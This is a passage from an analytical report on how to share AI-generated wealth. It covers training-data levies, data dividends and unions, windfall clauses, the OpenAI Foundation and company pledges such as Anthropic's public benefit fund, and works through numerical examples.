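The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, objects in its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) that a mandatory central body would rule out a competitive market for Indian training data. It also fears that compliance requirements would deter many genuine creators from taking part. Paul Keller of Open Future, writing in Bot Populi, criticises the Indian plan because it would pay only registered rightsholders.

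Under Open Future's plan, an EU fund would collect the money and national societies would pass it on. Each could deduct a fee, as happens when royalties cross a border. A single fund would still cost AI companies less than dealing with societies in 27 countries. Geiger wants an independent body, possibly a new EU copyright institution, to monitor the payments.

Collecting societies favour a large role for themselves. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) call them "uniquely equipped" to help creators and publishers earn money from AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that sells a collective AI licence. The claim has some merit because the societies already have members, bank details and databases of works, which a new body would need years to assemble.

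### Licences for uses that need no permission

A collecting society can sell only rights that its members hold and have entrusted to it. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, asks whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU law when they extend their AI licences to uses that copyright exceptions already allow.

EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works they can lawfully access, and owners cannot opt out. Anyone else may mine lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right. If a university buys a licence that includes mining for research, it pays for something it could already do for free, which moves money from its funders to the collecting society and its members. Whether a commercial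 buyer needs a licence may depend on whether each owner reserved the right in a valid form, so a society that assumes all its members did so may be selling permissions it does not hold.

Collecting societies can reasonably defend selling one licence that covers every use. Still herself treats the exact scope of the exceptions as uncertain for generative AI, though she considers it clear that companies need permission to include protected content in a system's output. A buyer may therefore prefer a single licence to a legal opinion on each use. But the EU directive on collecting societies requires them to negotiate licences in good faith, and a buyer cannot judge a price that combines permissions it needs with others it doesn't. Listing a separate price for each use would solve most of this problem.

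A levy set by law does not depend on mandates, because the law creates the duty to pay. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to charge for research that is now free. Open Future would exempt it.

### Why training money is harder to divide than music royalties

Streaming services can report every play of a song, but training an AI model produces no record of which book contributed to which sentence in its output. A developer feeds text through the model in small pieces, and each piece slightly changes some of the billions of numbers, called parameters, that the finished model uses for every answer.

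The European Parliament wants AI companies to publish an itemised list of the protected works they used for training. This would help collecting societies find the owners and catch companies that underreport, but it would not show how much each work contributed.

A collecting society cannot base payments only on what each work added to the model, because a single work adds almost nothing. But a model trained without any novels would write much worse fiction. The values of works measured one at a time therefore add up to far less than their combined value, and somebody has to divide the remainder by another method.

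The method must be a proxy, meaning something that a society can count and that stands in for contribution. Suppose a levy brings in €100 million for three groups whose writing appears in the training data:

- Bloggers wrote 16 million posts, averaging 450 words. They received €8 million in royalties from collecting societies last year.
- Songwriters wrote the lyrics of 4 million songs, averaging 200 words. They received €300 million.
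- Book authors wrote 400,000 books, averaging 80,000 words. They received €92 million.

| Group | Divided by number of works | Divided by volume of text | Divided by past royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers | €78.4 million | €18 million | €2 million |
| Songwriters | €19.6 million | €2 million | €75 million |
| Book authors | €2 million | €80 million | €23 million |

Each group ranks first under one rule and last under another. A book earns €4.90, the same as a blog post, if the society counts works, and €200 if it counts words. The choice of proxy can change a group's income by a factor of almost 40.

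None of the three rules for dividing the money is neutral. Paying per work overpays short works and encourages people to split or multiply them, which AI systems have made very easy. Paying per word rewards length and would encourage padding. Past royalties are the hardest basis to manipulate and the cheapest to administer, because collecting societies already have the figures. But they reflect how often radio stations played a song or libraries lent a book, which has little to do with training. Under this rule, anyone who never joined a society, including most bloggers, would receive nothing.

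Societies will probably favour past royalties, since their existing members would gain, so a legislature that lets them set the rule is in effect choosing past royalties. Combining the rules would moderate the split, but someone would still have to choose the weights, and the groups would argue about them. If half the money followed volume and half followed past royalties, book authors would receive €51.5 million, songwriters €38.5 million and bloggers €10 million.

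Senftleben suggests dividing the money among types of work according to how much of each type companies used for training, or how often users mention it in their prompts. Prompts at least measure demand for the AI system itself. If users ask for crime stories twice as often as for poems, crime writers would receive a larger share. He cites Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia's warning that highly popular works and artists could unbalance such a scheme. The AI companies also hold the prompt data, so the scheme would need a right to audit it.

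### Paying funds instead of individuals

The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson doubts that collective licensing is worthwhile. According to Senftleben, she argues that the training data contain billions of works, that administration would use up a significant part of the money, and that the remaining payments would be too small to support authors. She also fears that separate schemes in many countries would make AI development too expensive, especially for small companies.

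Senftleben replies that a levy would not require calculating what is due for each work. Collecting societies can divide the money by broad category and add it to their existing payments at little extra cost. A large part can also go to funds that support writers and artists. Since payment begins only when a company sells its system in a country, small developers would owe little until they had customers there.

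There is a legal precedent for paying levy money into social and cultural funds. Austria required its collecting societies to give half of the levy on private copying to social and cultural institutions, and Amazon challenged the scheme. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could pay authors indirectly in this way, partly because nobody can calculate the harm that private copying does to each author. The court required the institutions to actually benefit the people entitled to the money and to treat foreigners and nationals alike.

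Funds solve the problem of tiny payments but make capture harder to see. Under Senftleben's draft law, the money would go to funds "fostering and supporting human literary and artistic work", and almost any grant to an artist would fit that description. He prefers such funds to government grants because authors and performers can set the rules themselves, without the risk that officials will favour some kinds of art. In practice, the few members who take part in a society's decisions would set the rules. Foreign authors have a formal right to apply, but a novelist in Kenya is unlikely to hear of an Austrian hardship fund.

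Funds can also fail to spend the money they collect. The Takshashila Institution compares India's proposed royalties to a labour welfare fund that had collected 52 billion rupees without paying it out. If unspent money went to individual members in equal shares after a deadline, a fund's managers would have a reason to spend it.

Open Future would pay most of the levy to creators and rightsholders and a fixed share to the stewards of public content, such as libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Keller argues for this because most of the material behind AI systems comes from people whom collecting societies do not represent, including volunteers, public researchers and people posting online. In Bot Populi he concludes that paying only rightsholders would redistribute money within the commercial information industry. He would also spend part of a levy on publicly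 funded AI systems. *Open Future advocates a radical idea* (2025), by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, reports that not everyone was enthusiastic when he proposed such systems at a Brussels panel in October 2025.

Stewards and individual creators compete for the same money, so how the fund is divided matters more to creators than the administration fee. Suppose the fund has €100 million, stewards receive 25 per cent, and societies deduct a 15 per cent administration fee from the rest. If authors and performers are guaranteed half of what remains, they receive €31.9 million. Halving the fee would add €2.8 million. Raising the guaranteed share from half to two-thirds would add €10.6 million, at the expense of publishers, labels and studios.

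## Paying individuals for their data

Most of the people whose posts, clicks and photographs helped to train AI systems will never join a collecting society. Data dividends are an attempt to pay them, and the idea dates from before today's AI companies had revenue.

In *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl argue that people who use Facebook or Google are working for those companies, which learn from what users type and click. Users get only the free service in return, because no single user can credibly threaten to withdraw her data. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), call the current system "data as capital", in which companies collect data as a by-product of consumption and keep the returns. They propose treating data as labour and giving users the returns, so that users would supply more and better data. Two of them worked at Microsoft,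 and they acknowledge that companies that collect less data than Google and Facebook might gain from paying for it.

The idea reached politics on 12 February 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). According to KQED, he had asked aides to develop a proposal but gave no hint whether he wanted a tax, individual refunds or something else. Politicians now apply the idea to AI companies. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, told a crowd in 2026 that "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would pay Americans $1,000 a year from a public fund holding shares in AI companies (Wright, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans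 $1,000 a Year*).

These proposals use similar language for three different designs:

- **Individual payment.** Someone works out what each person's data was worth and pays that person.
- **Collective bargaining.** People authorise a data union or another agent to negotiate for them, and the agent divides the proceeds.
- **Equal payment.** A government charges AI companies and pays every resident the same amount, whatever data they supplied.

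Talarico speaks of royalties, which suggests paying people according to what they contributed, but his plan would give every citizen a stake in the companies, which is closer to equal payment. Equal payment requires only a list of citizens, not a measure of each person's contribution.

### Who gains when a formula values the data

In 2019, Vincent and colleagues simulated paying individuals for their data. They trained models to classify examples from ten datasets, including bank customer records, heart patient records and online reviews. Then they estimated how much each model's error would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining a model once for every example would have taken too long, so they used influence functions, a statistical method that uses the trained model to estimate the change.

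Some examples make a model worse. The researchers assumed that no early scheme would charge people for such data. They tried four rules for turning the scores into payments. The last column of the table compares groups by age, sex or race in the three datasets that recorded those traits.

| Payment rule | How it works | Median payment to the lower-paid group for each $1 to the higher-paid group (average) |
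|---|---|---|
| Shift | Raise all scores equally until the lowest is zero, then pay in proportion | $1.00 |
| Two tiers | Pay people above the median score twice as much as those below it | $0.70 |
| Size of effect | Pay for any large effect on the model, helpful or harmful | $0.56 |
| Helpful data only | Pay nothing for harmful data, and pay for the rest in proportion | $0.24 |

Where each person supplied one example, the shift rule paid almost everyone the same. The rules that paid for the size of the effect, or only for helpful data, sometimes produced far more unequal dividends. Some had a Gini index of around 80, compared with 39.1 for US incomes, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one person takes everything. In a dataset on personal income, paying for the size of the effect gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. The women had contributed no less,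 but the model changed less when it lost one of their records.

Amazon and Yelp reviews raised another problem, because one person can write hundreds. Paying a flat sum per review already made payments to reviewers very unequal, and the shift rule was no better. Adding up each reviewer's scores before applying the shift rule nearly eliminated the inequality, with a Gini index of at most 1.6, since a prolific reviewer's helpful and harmful reviews can offset each other.

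These results weaken the case for measuring each person's contribution. Payments under the shift rule were so close to a flat sum per example that a designer could have skipped the measurement. The rules under which measurement mattered gave large rewards to a few people on weak evidence. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.93 for the simplest models but 0.24 for a neural network, the type closest to current AI systems. The simulated models were tiny by today's standards, so the exact figures would not carry over to a chatbot. A scheme's operator would still have to choose a rule, and could choose one that favours its best customers while calling it a reward for merit.

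### When the agent earns more than the contributor

The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) assumed that a modest tax would raise $1.31 billion a year, or about $33 for each of roughly 40 million Californians. This is a share of tax revenue, not a market price. The group doubts that any market exists for one person's data, because the data becomes valuable only when companies combine it with data from many other people.

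Suppose an agent nevertheless sells a person's data for $33 a year and takes a 25 per cent commission. Assume also that checking that the member is one real person costs $6 and sending the money costs $4, and that both costs come out of the member's share.

| Annual value of the data | Agent's commission | Checking and payment | Contributor receives | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $15.00 | $10 | $35.00 | 58% |
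| $33 | $8.25 | $10 | $14.75 | 45% |
| $20 | $5.00 | $10 | $5.00 | 25% |
| $15 | $3.75 | $10 | $1.25 | 8% |

If V is the value of the data, c the commission rate and k the fixed cost, the agent receives cV and the contributor receives (1 − c)V − k. The two amounts are equal when V = k ÷ (1 − 2c), which is $20 here. Below that value the agent earns more than the contributor, and below $13.33 the contributor gets nothing. With a 40 per cent commission the two amounts are equal at $50, so on $33 of data the agent would earn $13.20 and the contributor $9.80. At 50 per cent or more the agent always earns more than the contributor.

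Making the agent pay the fixed cost out of its commission would guarantee members 75 per cent. But the agent would then lose money on anyone whose data sold for less than $40, so it would turn them away. Those it rejected would probably include the people who use the internet least.

A platform that must pay each user $33 a year could also recover the money by charging $33 for an account. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) points out that people who need a service to take part in modern economic life have little choice about using it. Those people would have to pay.

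### What data unions have paid

The payments on record are much smaller than $33. Swash, a browser extension, collected its members' browsing habits along with their age, gender and household income. Marketing Brew's *These groups want to collect your data in exchange for crypto* (2022) reported that Swash had distributed about 1.08 million of its own digital tokens, worth 2.2 cents each, to roughly 250,000 members. That is about $24,000 in total, or about nine cents per member, while Swash had raised $19 million from investors. Its marketing chief said that payouts had averaged a few tokens a month, but even that would be worth only about a dollar a year.

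Swash had found one buyer for the data. Swash created the tokens itself, so their value is a poor guide to what that buyer paid, and nobody outside the company could calculate the share of the payment that reached users.

Brave, a web browser, paid users up to $5 a month if they agreed to see its own advertisements. It was paying for attention more than for data, and its executive Luke Mulks rejected the label "data union". The working group also describes MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative that passes its members' medical data to commercial users and pays the members no cash. Members who joined to support medical research may well be satisfied with that.

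The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes data dividends because they encourage people to see their data as something to sell rather than as a matter of rights. The sums paid so far strengthen its objection, since nine cents is poor compensation for a record of everything a person reads online.

### The agent's interest in selling

An agent on commission earns nothing from members who refuse to sell. Suppose a union has a million members and takes a 25 per cent commission. One buyer offers $20 a head for everybody's data, to use as it likes. Another offers $30 a head but accepts strict limits on use, and 600,000 members agree to sell on those terms. The unrestricted deal brings in $20 million and pays the agent $5 million. The restricted deal brings in $18 million and pays the agent $4.5 million, although each seller would receive $22.50 instead of $15 and the other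 400,000 would keep their privacy.

Commission also gives the agent too little reason to hold out for a better price. If six more months of negotiation would cost the agent $600,000 and raise the unrestricted offer from $20 to $22, sales would rise by $2 million. Members would receive $1.5 million of that and the agent only $500,000, so the agent would accept $20. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson similarly found that American estate agents sold their own houses for about 3.7 per cent more than clients' comparable houses and left them on the market about nine and a half days longer.

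*Data Cooperatives* (2025) distinguishes unions, which try to get the most value from outside buyers, from cooperatives, which focus on governing data fairly among their members. A cooperative should find it easier to refuse a sale, but it still has to pay its staff. Charging members a flat fee would remove its incentive to sell data, but also its incentive to get good terms when it does sell.

Posner and Weyl would give a data union much more power than an ordinary agent has. Members would reach their Facebook accounts through the union's platform, so the union could enforce a strike by limiting or closing their access. Posner and Weyl concede that data unions might abuse this power but think the benefits are greater. Unlike an author leaving a literary agent, a member who wanted to leave a data union might have to risk losing touch with her friends.

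### Neutrality, loyalty and bargaining by sector

The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates companies that connect people who hold data with those who want to use it. Such an intermediary must run the service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. Its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys its other services. When it helps individuals exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the requirement for a separate legal entity with a looser requirement for functional separation.

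These rules address intermediaries that secretly work for a buyer or for themselves. They do not limit commissions, so an intermediary can comply with all of them and still prefer the unrestricted $20 deal.

The California working group would go further and impose strict fiduciary duties, which oblige an agent to put its members' interests before its own. It would require data cooperatives to be independent of the businesses that use data and forbid them to sign data away permanently. A cheated member could sue for breach of these duties, but few would do so over $15 a year, so a regulator or a group action would have to enforce them.

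Even a loyal agent has a weak bargaining position, because one person's data reveals a good deal about others, which is why *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls such data "social". A company that wants to predict what a town's residents will buy may need records from only a tenth of them. If it can buy those records cheaply, the other residents gain nothing by refusing to sell, and a union representing them has little to bargain with. The working group therefore wants a forum where one cooperative could claim damages from another whose deals harmed people outside its membership.

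Sectoral bargaining, in which one body negotiates for a whole industry or type of contributor, would stop buyers from going to the cheapest seller. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition drives the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Sellers who set prices together may break competition law, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask governments for safe harbours to protect joint bargaining.

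RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* would pair these bodies with an individual right to opt out. The non-profit, where Prewitt works, is also helping to build them. With partners, it has written legal and governance rules for a dataset of British choir recordings, and it is developing a tool that news organisations could use to control AI training on their articles. A choir can bargain because it can record something that a buyer cannot easily find elsewhere, an advantage the average person's browsing history does not offer.

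### What data-labelling contracts show

People who label data for AI companies are paid through a contractor, an arrangement that resembles a data union. In January 2023 Time magazine reported on a contract between OpenAI and Sama, a company whose Kenyan staff labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11 to 16 per cent.

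Sama replied that the fee also covered buildings, benefits and the salaries of managers and quality checkers. Some of the gap must also have been tax, since the reported wages were take-home pay. Sama's accounts would be needed to tell whether the rest was a fair charge or capture, but if each $2 of pay required another $4 in tax and overheads, $6.50 an hour would remain unexplained.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, shows that a high delivered share does not guarantee good pay. Amazon's basic fee is 20 per cent on top of the worker's pay, so about 83 per cent of the buyer's money reaches the worker. Yet a 2018 study of 2,676 workers, led by Kotaro Hara, found median earnings of only about $2 an hour. Buyers set low prices, and workers had little power to raise them. Arindrajit Dube and others ran experiments that randomly varied pay on the site, and estimated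 in 2020 that a buyer who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of the work. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues found an even weaker response among people whom Microsoft paid in loyalty points for searching on Bing. A company that pays for personal data could therefore cut the price and lose almost none of the supply.

Part of the industry has changed since the Sama contract ended in 2022. In 2025 the labelling company Mercor said that its contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and bankers, earned more than $85 an hour on average. Their scarce knowledge gives them bargaining power that Sama's workers lacked. Later research on workers in poorer countries, such as the Data Workers' Inquiry that began in 2024, relies largely on what the workers themselves report. They know their wages but seldom know what the client paid, so the Kenyan figures can't be treated as an industry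 average. A buyer could let workers see how much of the fee the contractor keeps by requiring the contractor to disclose the fee to them.

### Dropping individual measurement

The California working group rejected both paying people according to the value of their data and paying everyone the same amount. It thought that valuing each person's data was unreliable and would encourage people to give up privacy for money. Equal payments would be tiny, and in a recession legislators might cut services to protect the payments, as the group says happened in Alaska. It preferred a tax based on the number of users whose data a company holds, with the money going to education, public internet access and savings accounts for newborn children. The group acknowledged that this would make the state the intermediary.

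*The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) objects that intermediaries in a tax-and-dividend scheme reduce the share that reaches people. It proposes that data trusts deal directly with service providers and let members decide how to divide the surplus. But a data trust is also an intermediary, and the people who run it face the same temptations as those who run a data union.

In June 2026 Nicholas Vincent, who led the 2019 simulations, proposed a tax based on the premise that every powerful AI system depends on data the public created. The law would presume that a fixed share of the profit from such a system, perhaps half, came from that data. A company could reduce the share by proving that it had licensed its data and that the licensed data accounted for what the model could do. Auditors would check the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules.

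In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in economic rent, meaning profit beyond what its makers needed to stay in business. The presumption makes $5 billion taxable. If the company shows that it licensed half of the data that mattered, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. Nobody has to estimate the value of one person's clicks, and a company that keeps poor records pays more.

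The tax break could still send money to the wrong people. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the licences in this example would save the company $500 million, so it could pay up to that much for them without losing money. The payments would go to whoever holds the rights, including platforms that license their users' posts and pay the users nothing. The public would lose $500 million in tax, and the users might gain none of it. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting only licences that guarantee creators a stated share. Vincent warns that the scheme would fail if companies captured the auditors, who would decide how much tax each company owes.

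The presumptive tax also removes the personal claim that made data dividends attractive. A volunteer who wrote thousands of encyclopaedia articles would have no more right to the money than someone who wrote none, and could not withhold the articles by refusing payment. The tax would not reward anyone for producing better data, although that incentive was the main economic argument for treating data as labour. Contributors abroad could lose most, because a national treasury would collect the money and decide whether to send them any. Vincent would prefer a single global fund but thinks national funds that contribute part of their revenue to shared international purposes are more realistic.

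## Windfall clauses and company foundations

A company can adopt a windfall clause by signing it, whereas Vincent's tax would have to pass a legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues first posted the idea in December 2019 and published a full report in 2020. They wanted companies to sign early, because a promise to share enormous profits costs little while such profits are unlikely and far more once a company expects them.

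### The formula

A windfall clause commits a company to give away a share of its annual pre-tax profit that rises with the size of that profit relative to world economic output. The rates apply in bands, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration, using the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share the company gives | Profit in this band | Donation |
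|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.1 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.1 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 per cent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so earning another dollar never leaves the company worse off.

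These thresholds are very high. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would start paying at a profit of about $120 billion and reach the 20 per cent rate at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the company would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 per cent band.

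The formula also raises far less if the profits are split among several companies. One company with profits of 4.5 per cent of world output would give about $850 billion at today's prices. Five companies with profits of 0.9 per cent each would give about $48 billion in total, although workers who had lost their jobs to AI would be no better off than in the first case.

The low odds of ever paying also make the clause lawful. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance that the company reaches $5 trillion by 2060 and then pays $488 billion every year for ever. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the cost in 2019 at $649 million. The usual discounting formula gives closer to $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company. Shareholders would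 have about three years after signing to challenge the clause, so a court should reject a lawsuit filed only once the company earns the profits.

### Moving profit out of the clause

Because the rates rise with earnings, a company could owe less by splitting up. At today's world output, a company that earned $3 trillion would owe $370.8 billion. If it split into two equal companies that had both signed, they would owe $141.6 billion in total. If only one had signed, the total would fall to $70.8 billion.

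The problem is most obvious when only a subsidiary signs the clause. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, which develops Google's AI models. If DeepMind alone signed, Alphabet could record the income from DeepMind's models in its cloud or advertising business. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever they arise, which is stricter than many tax rules.

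They also argue that a company would gain nothing by selling its AI business to a buyer outside the clause, because the sale price would count as profit. That holds if the buyer pays full value. The clause offers less protection if the company sells before anyone recognises what the technology is worth, or if it demerges the business by giving its shareholders shares in a new firm. A demerger brings in no sale price, and the same people still own both companies. A careful clause would bind any successor that takes over the technology.

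Anna Yelizarova is a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that develops ways to share AI wealth. In *The Missing Institution*, she doubts that a profit threshold can work, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching it indefinitely. This avoidance would not show up in the delivered share. She suggests giving a public body shares in the companies instead. If a company reinvests $100 billion, it reports less profit, but its shareholders still own whatever the investment produces.

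According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of windfall clauses under English law, a share-based clause could be practically impossible if a company's constitution does not allow it and its shareholders refuse to change it. The paper also identifies a small risk that the competition regulator would declare an industry-wide clause void.

### Who controls the money afterwards

Once the company has paid, the result depends on who receives the money and who can dismiss them.

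| Who receives the money | Who decides how to spend it | Who appoints them | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own giving programme | Managers | The company | Shareholders |
| A foundation linked to the company | The foundation's directors | Often the sitting directors or the founders | A state attorney general |
| An independent trust | Trustees, within written purposes | Whoever the trust's rules name | The attorney general, and anyone the rules allow to sue |
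| A government | Ministers and legislators | Voters | Voters and courts |
| Every person directly | Each recipient | Nobody, though somebody must keep the list | Recipients who know what they are due |

If the company keeps control, its chief executive will usually choose which causes to fund. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* predicts that a board would stop the worst abuses, such as buying yachts, but let the executive choose between an opera house and a civil liberties group. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, and some have filled the board with friends. The power to direct hundreds of billions of dollars would give an executive another reason to win the race to build the most powerful system.

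O'Keefe and colleagues outline three possible independent distributors. The first is a fund whose experts would make grants where the evidence shows the greatest benefit to human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would finance teams that use AI for development goals, and companies, governments, experts and elected representatives would share the seats on its oversight board.

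The expert fund has the most detailed safeguards. Several managers would have to approve each grant, no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country, and a cap on each grant would limit the damage from a single bribe. Another proposed safeguard is secret voting, which would protect managers from threats but also hide which of them had supported a bad grant.

The trust for everyone would give people the clearest claim, but $488 billion shared among ten billion people is about $49 each, and the trust would still have to get the money to them. Such a trust could also buy the company or some of its assets. The purchase would return part of the donation to the shareholders, so the trustees would need an independent valuation before agreeing to a price.

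A government is the only recipient on the list that voters can remove, but it may have its own reasons to refuse or misdirect the money. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made huge profits from uranium in the Congo, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare there. The Congolese had no say in the response. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the governor declined, because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

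### Who can enforce the promise

In the original design, the distributor signs the contract with the company and can sue if the company does not pay. This offers little protection if the company founded the distributor and chose its directors. American courts generally treat a promise to a charity as binding, but *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* questions what a court could then order. Damages compensate the plaintiff for a loss, and a distributor that meant to give all the money away may struggle to show that it lost much. A clause that turns the formula into a definite debt, payable on a fixed date, would leave less to dispute.

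The distributor also needs oversight. In most American states, only the attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and has little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter give an outside body the right to monitor its managers and sue them. They also want the company to pay the distributor's legal costs and to share any AI system that would give the company an advantage in litigation. Even so, a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars could probably outspend anyone who sues it.

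### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and returns above the investors' caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new company, plus rights to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

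The exchange leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does extremely well. Suppose the old caps had let investors take the first $1 trillion. If the company were worth $800 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, while its 26 per cent stake would be worth $208 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, against $1.3 trillion plus whatever the extra rights bring. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause for the second case. The company and its investors renegotiated the promise with the non-profit before the non-profit had received any money from it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California bargained over the terms on the public's behalf, but no one represented the rest of humanity, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

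At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, about $167 billion in total. That made it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation had begun the year with about $14 million.

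The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. The comparison is harsh, since it had held the new shares for only two months. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If it kept approving grants at that rate, it would need almost 17 years to award the $25 billion it promised at the restructuring for curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks.

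American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply. If it did, the foundation would have to pay out about $8 billion a year. Keeping shares that are rising in value may well produce more for recipients later, and a new charity that tried to spend $8 billion in its first year would probably waste some of it. But while the shares stay in the foundation, nobody outside it benefits, and no rule sets a deadline for paying out their value.

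The foundation also controls the company because it appoints the board, a power that does not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft holds slightly more of the company, 27 per cent, but appoints none of the directors (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The foundation could therefore sell shares to pay for grants without necessarily losing control.

The OpenAI Foundation oversees the company that funds it, an unusual arrangement that should make it hard for the company to stop paying. But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the restructuring nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. The same people therefore decide how hard to press the company on safety, when to sell the foundation's shares in it and which outside groups to fund. A researcher who criticises OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to apply for a grant. The conflict of interest would ease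 if most of the foundation's directors had no role at the company and an outside body appointed some of them.

### Anthropic and other company pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a "public benefit fund" whose priorities include labour market disruption. *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the plan still needed shareholders' approval and that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic.

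That legal form puts the fund near the top of the table above, among the company's own giving programmes. It has no separate owner and is not bound by the ban on distributing profits that applies to non-profits. Anthropic indirectly owns the shares until the fund gives them away, or sells them and spends the proceeds. A later board could change the fund's priorities unless the company binds itself not to. The fund's advantage over a windfall clause is that the shares have value now, and no profit threshold has to be met first.

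Anthropic's employees already direct some of the company's wealth to charity. According to Basic Income Today's *How “windfall profits” from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, the company has added three shares for each one that an employee donates, on up to half of the employee's shares. If an employee with 10,000 shares gave away 5,000, Anthropic would add 15,000. This lets many people choose the causes, but they are well paid and work in one industry, and they may not choose the charities that a laid-off clerk would. Two of Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares.

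Hours after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk said he would give every American child one share in SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI. If each child held the share in their own name, no trustee would choose which causes to fund. So far the plan is only a statement, and children outside the United States would get nothing.

When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1 per cent of its equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation. That wording left the company to decide what counted as a contribution. O'Keefe and colleagues record that Google followed through the next year.

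### The Windfall Trust's global dividend

The Windfall Trust takes its name from the second distributor in the 2020 report and has a similar aim. Yelizarova proposes a global fund that would make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities and expanding as more money came in. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, has been researching the legal structure, governance and payout rules for such a trust.

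Yelizarova considers how recipients can lose an asset after they receive it. After the Soviet collapse, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand the vouchers, so they sold them cheaply to brokers. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, and she credits a public information campaign and a steadier economy. A global trust could prevent such sales by making each person's claim non-transferable, but then people could not sell when they badly needed the money.

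She also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get broad exemptions from copyright and everyone else gets an income. Authors and artists would partly finance this dividend by giving up payment for their particular works in return for the same sum as everyone else. A designer who adopted the bargain should count their loss as an offset against the dividend.

The fund has no guaranteed source of money. Besides company shares, Yelizarova considers funding it through national taxes and payments from firms for permission to keep using advanced AI after replacing large numbers of workers. Each source depends on governments or AI companies acting together, and she describes the institution as experimental.

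### Tobacco and opioid money

Supporters of corporate funds often assume that money set aside for a purpose will be spent on it. Two American settlements can be used to test this assumption, although courts and state governments forced both on the companies.

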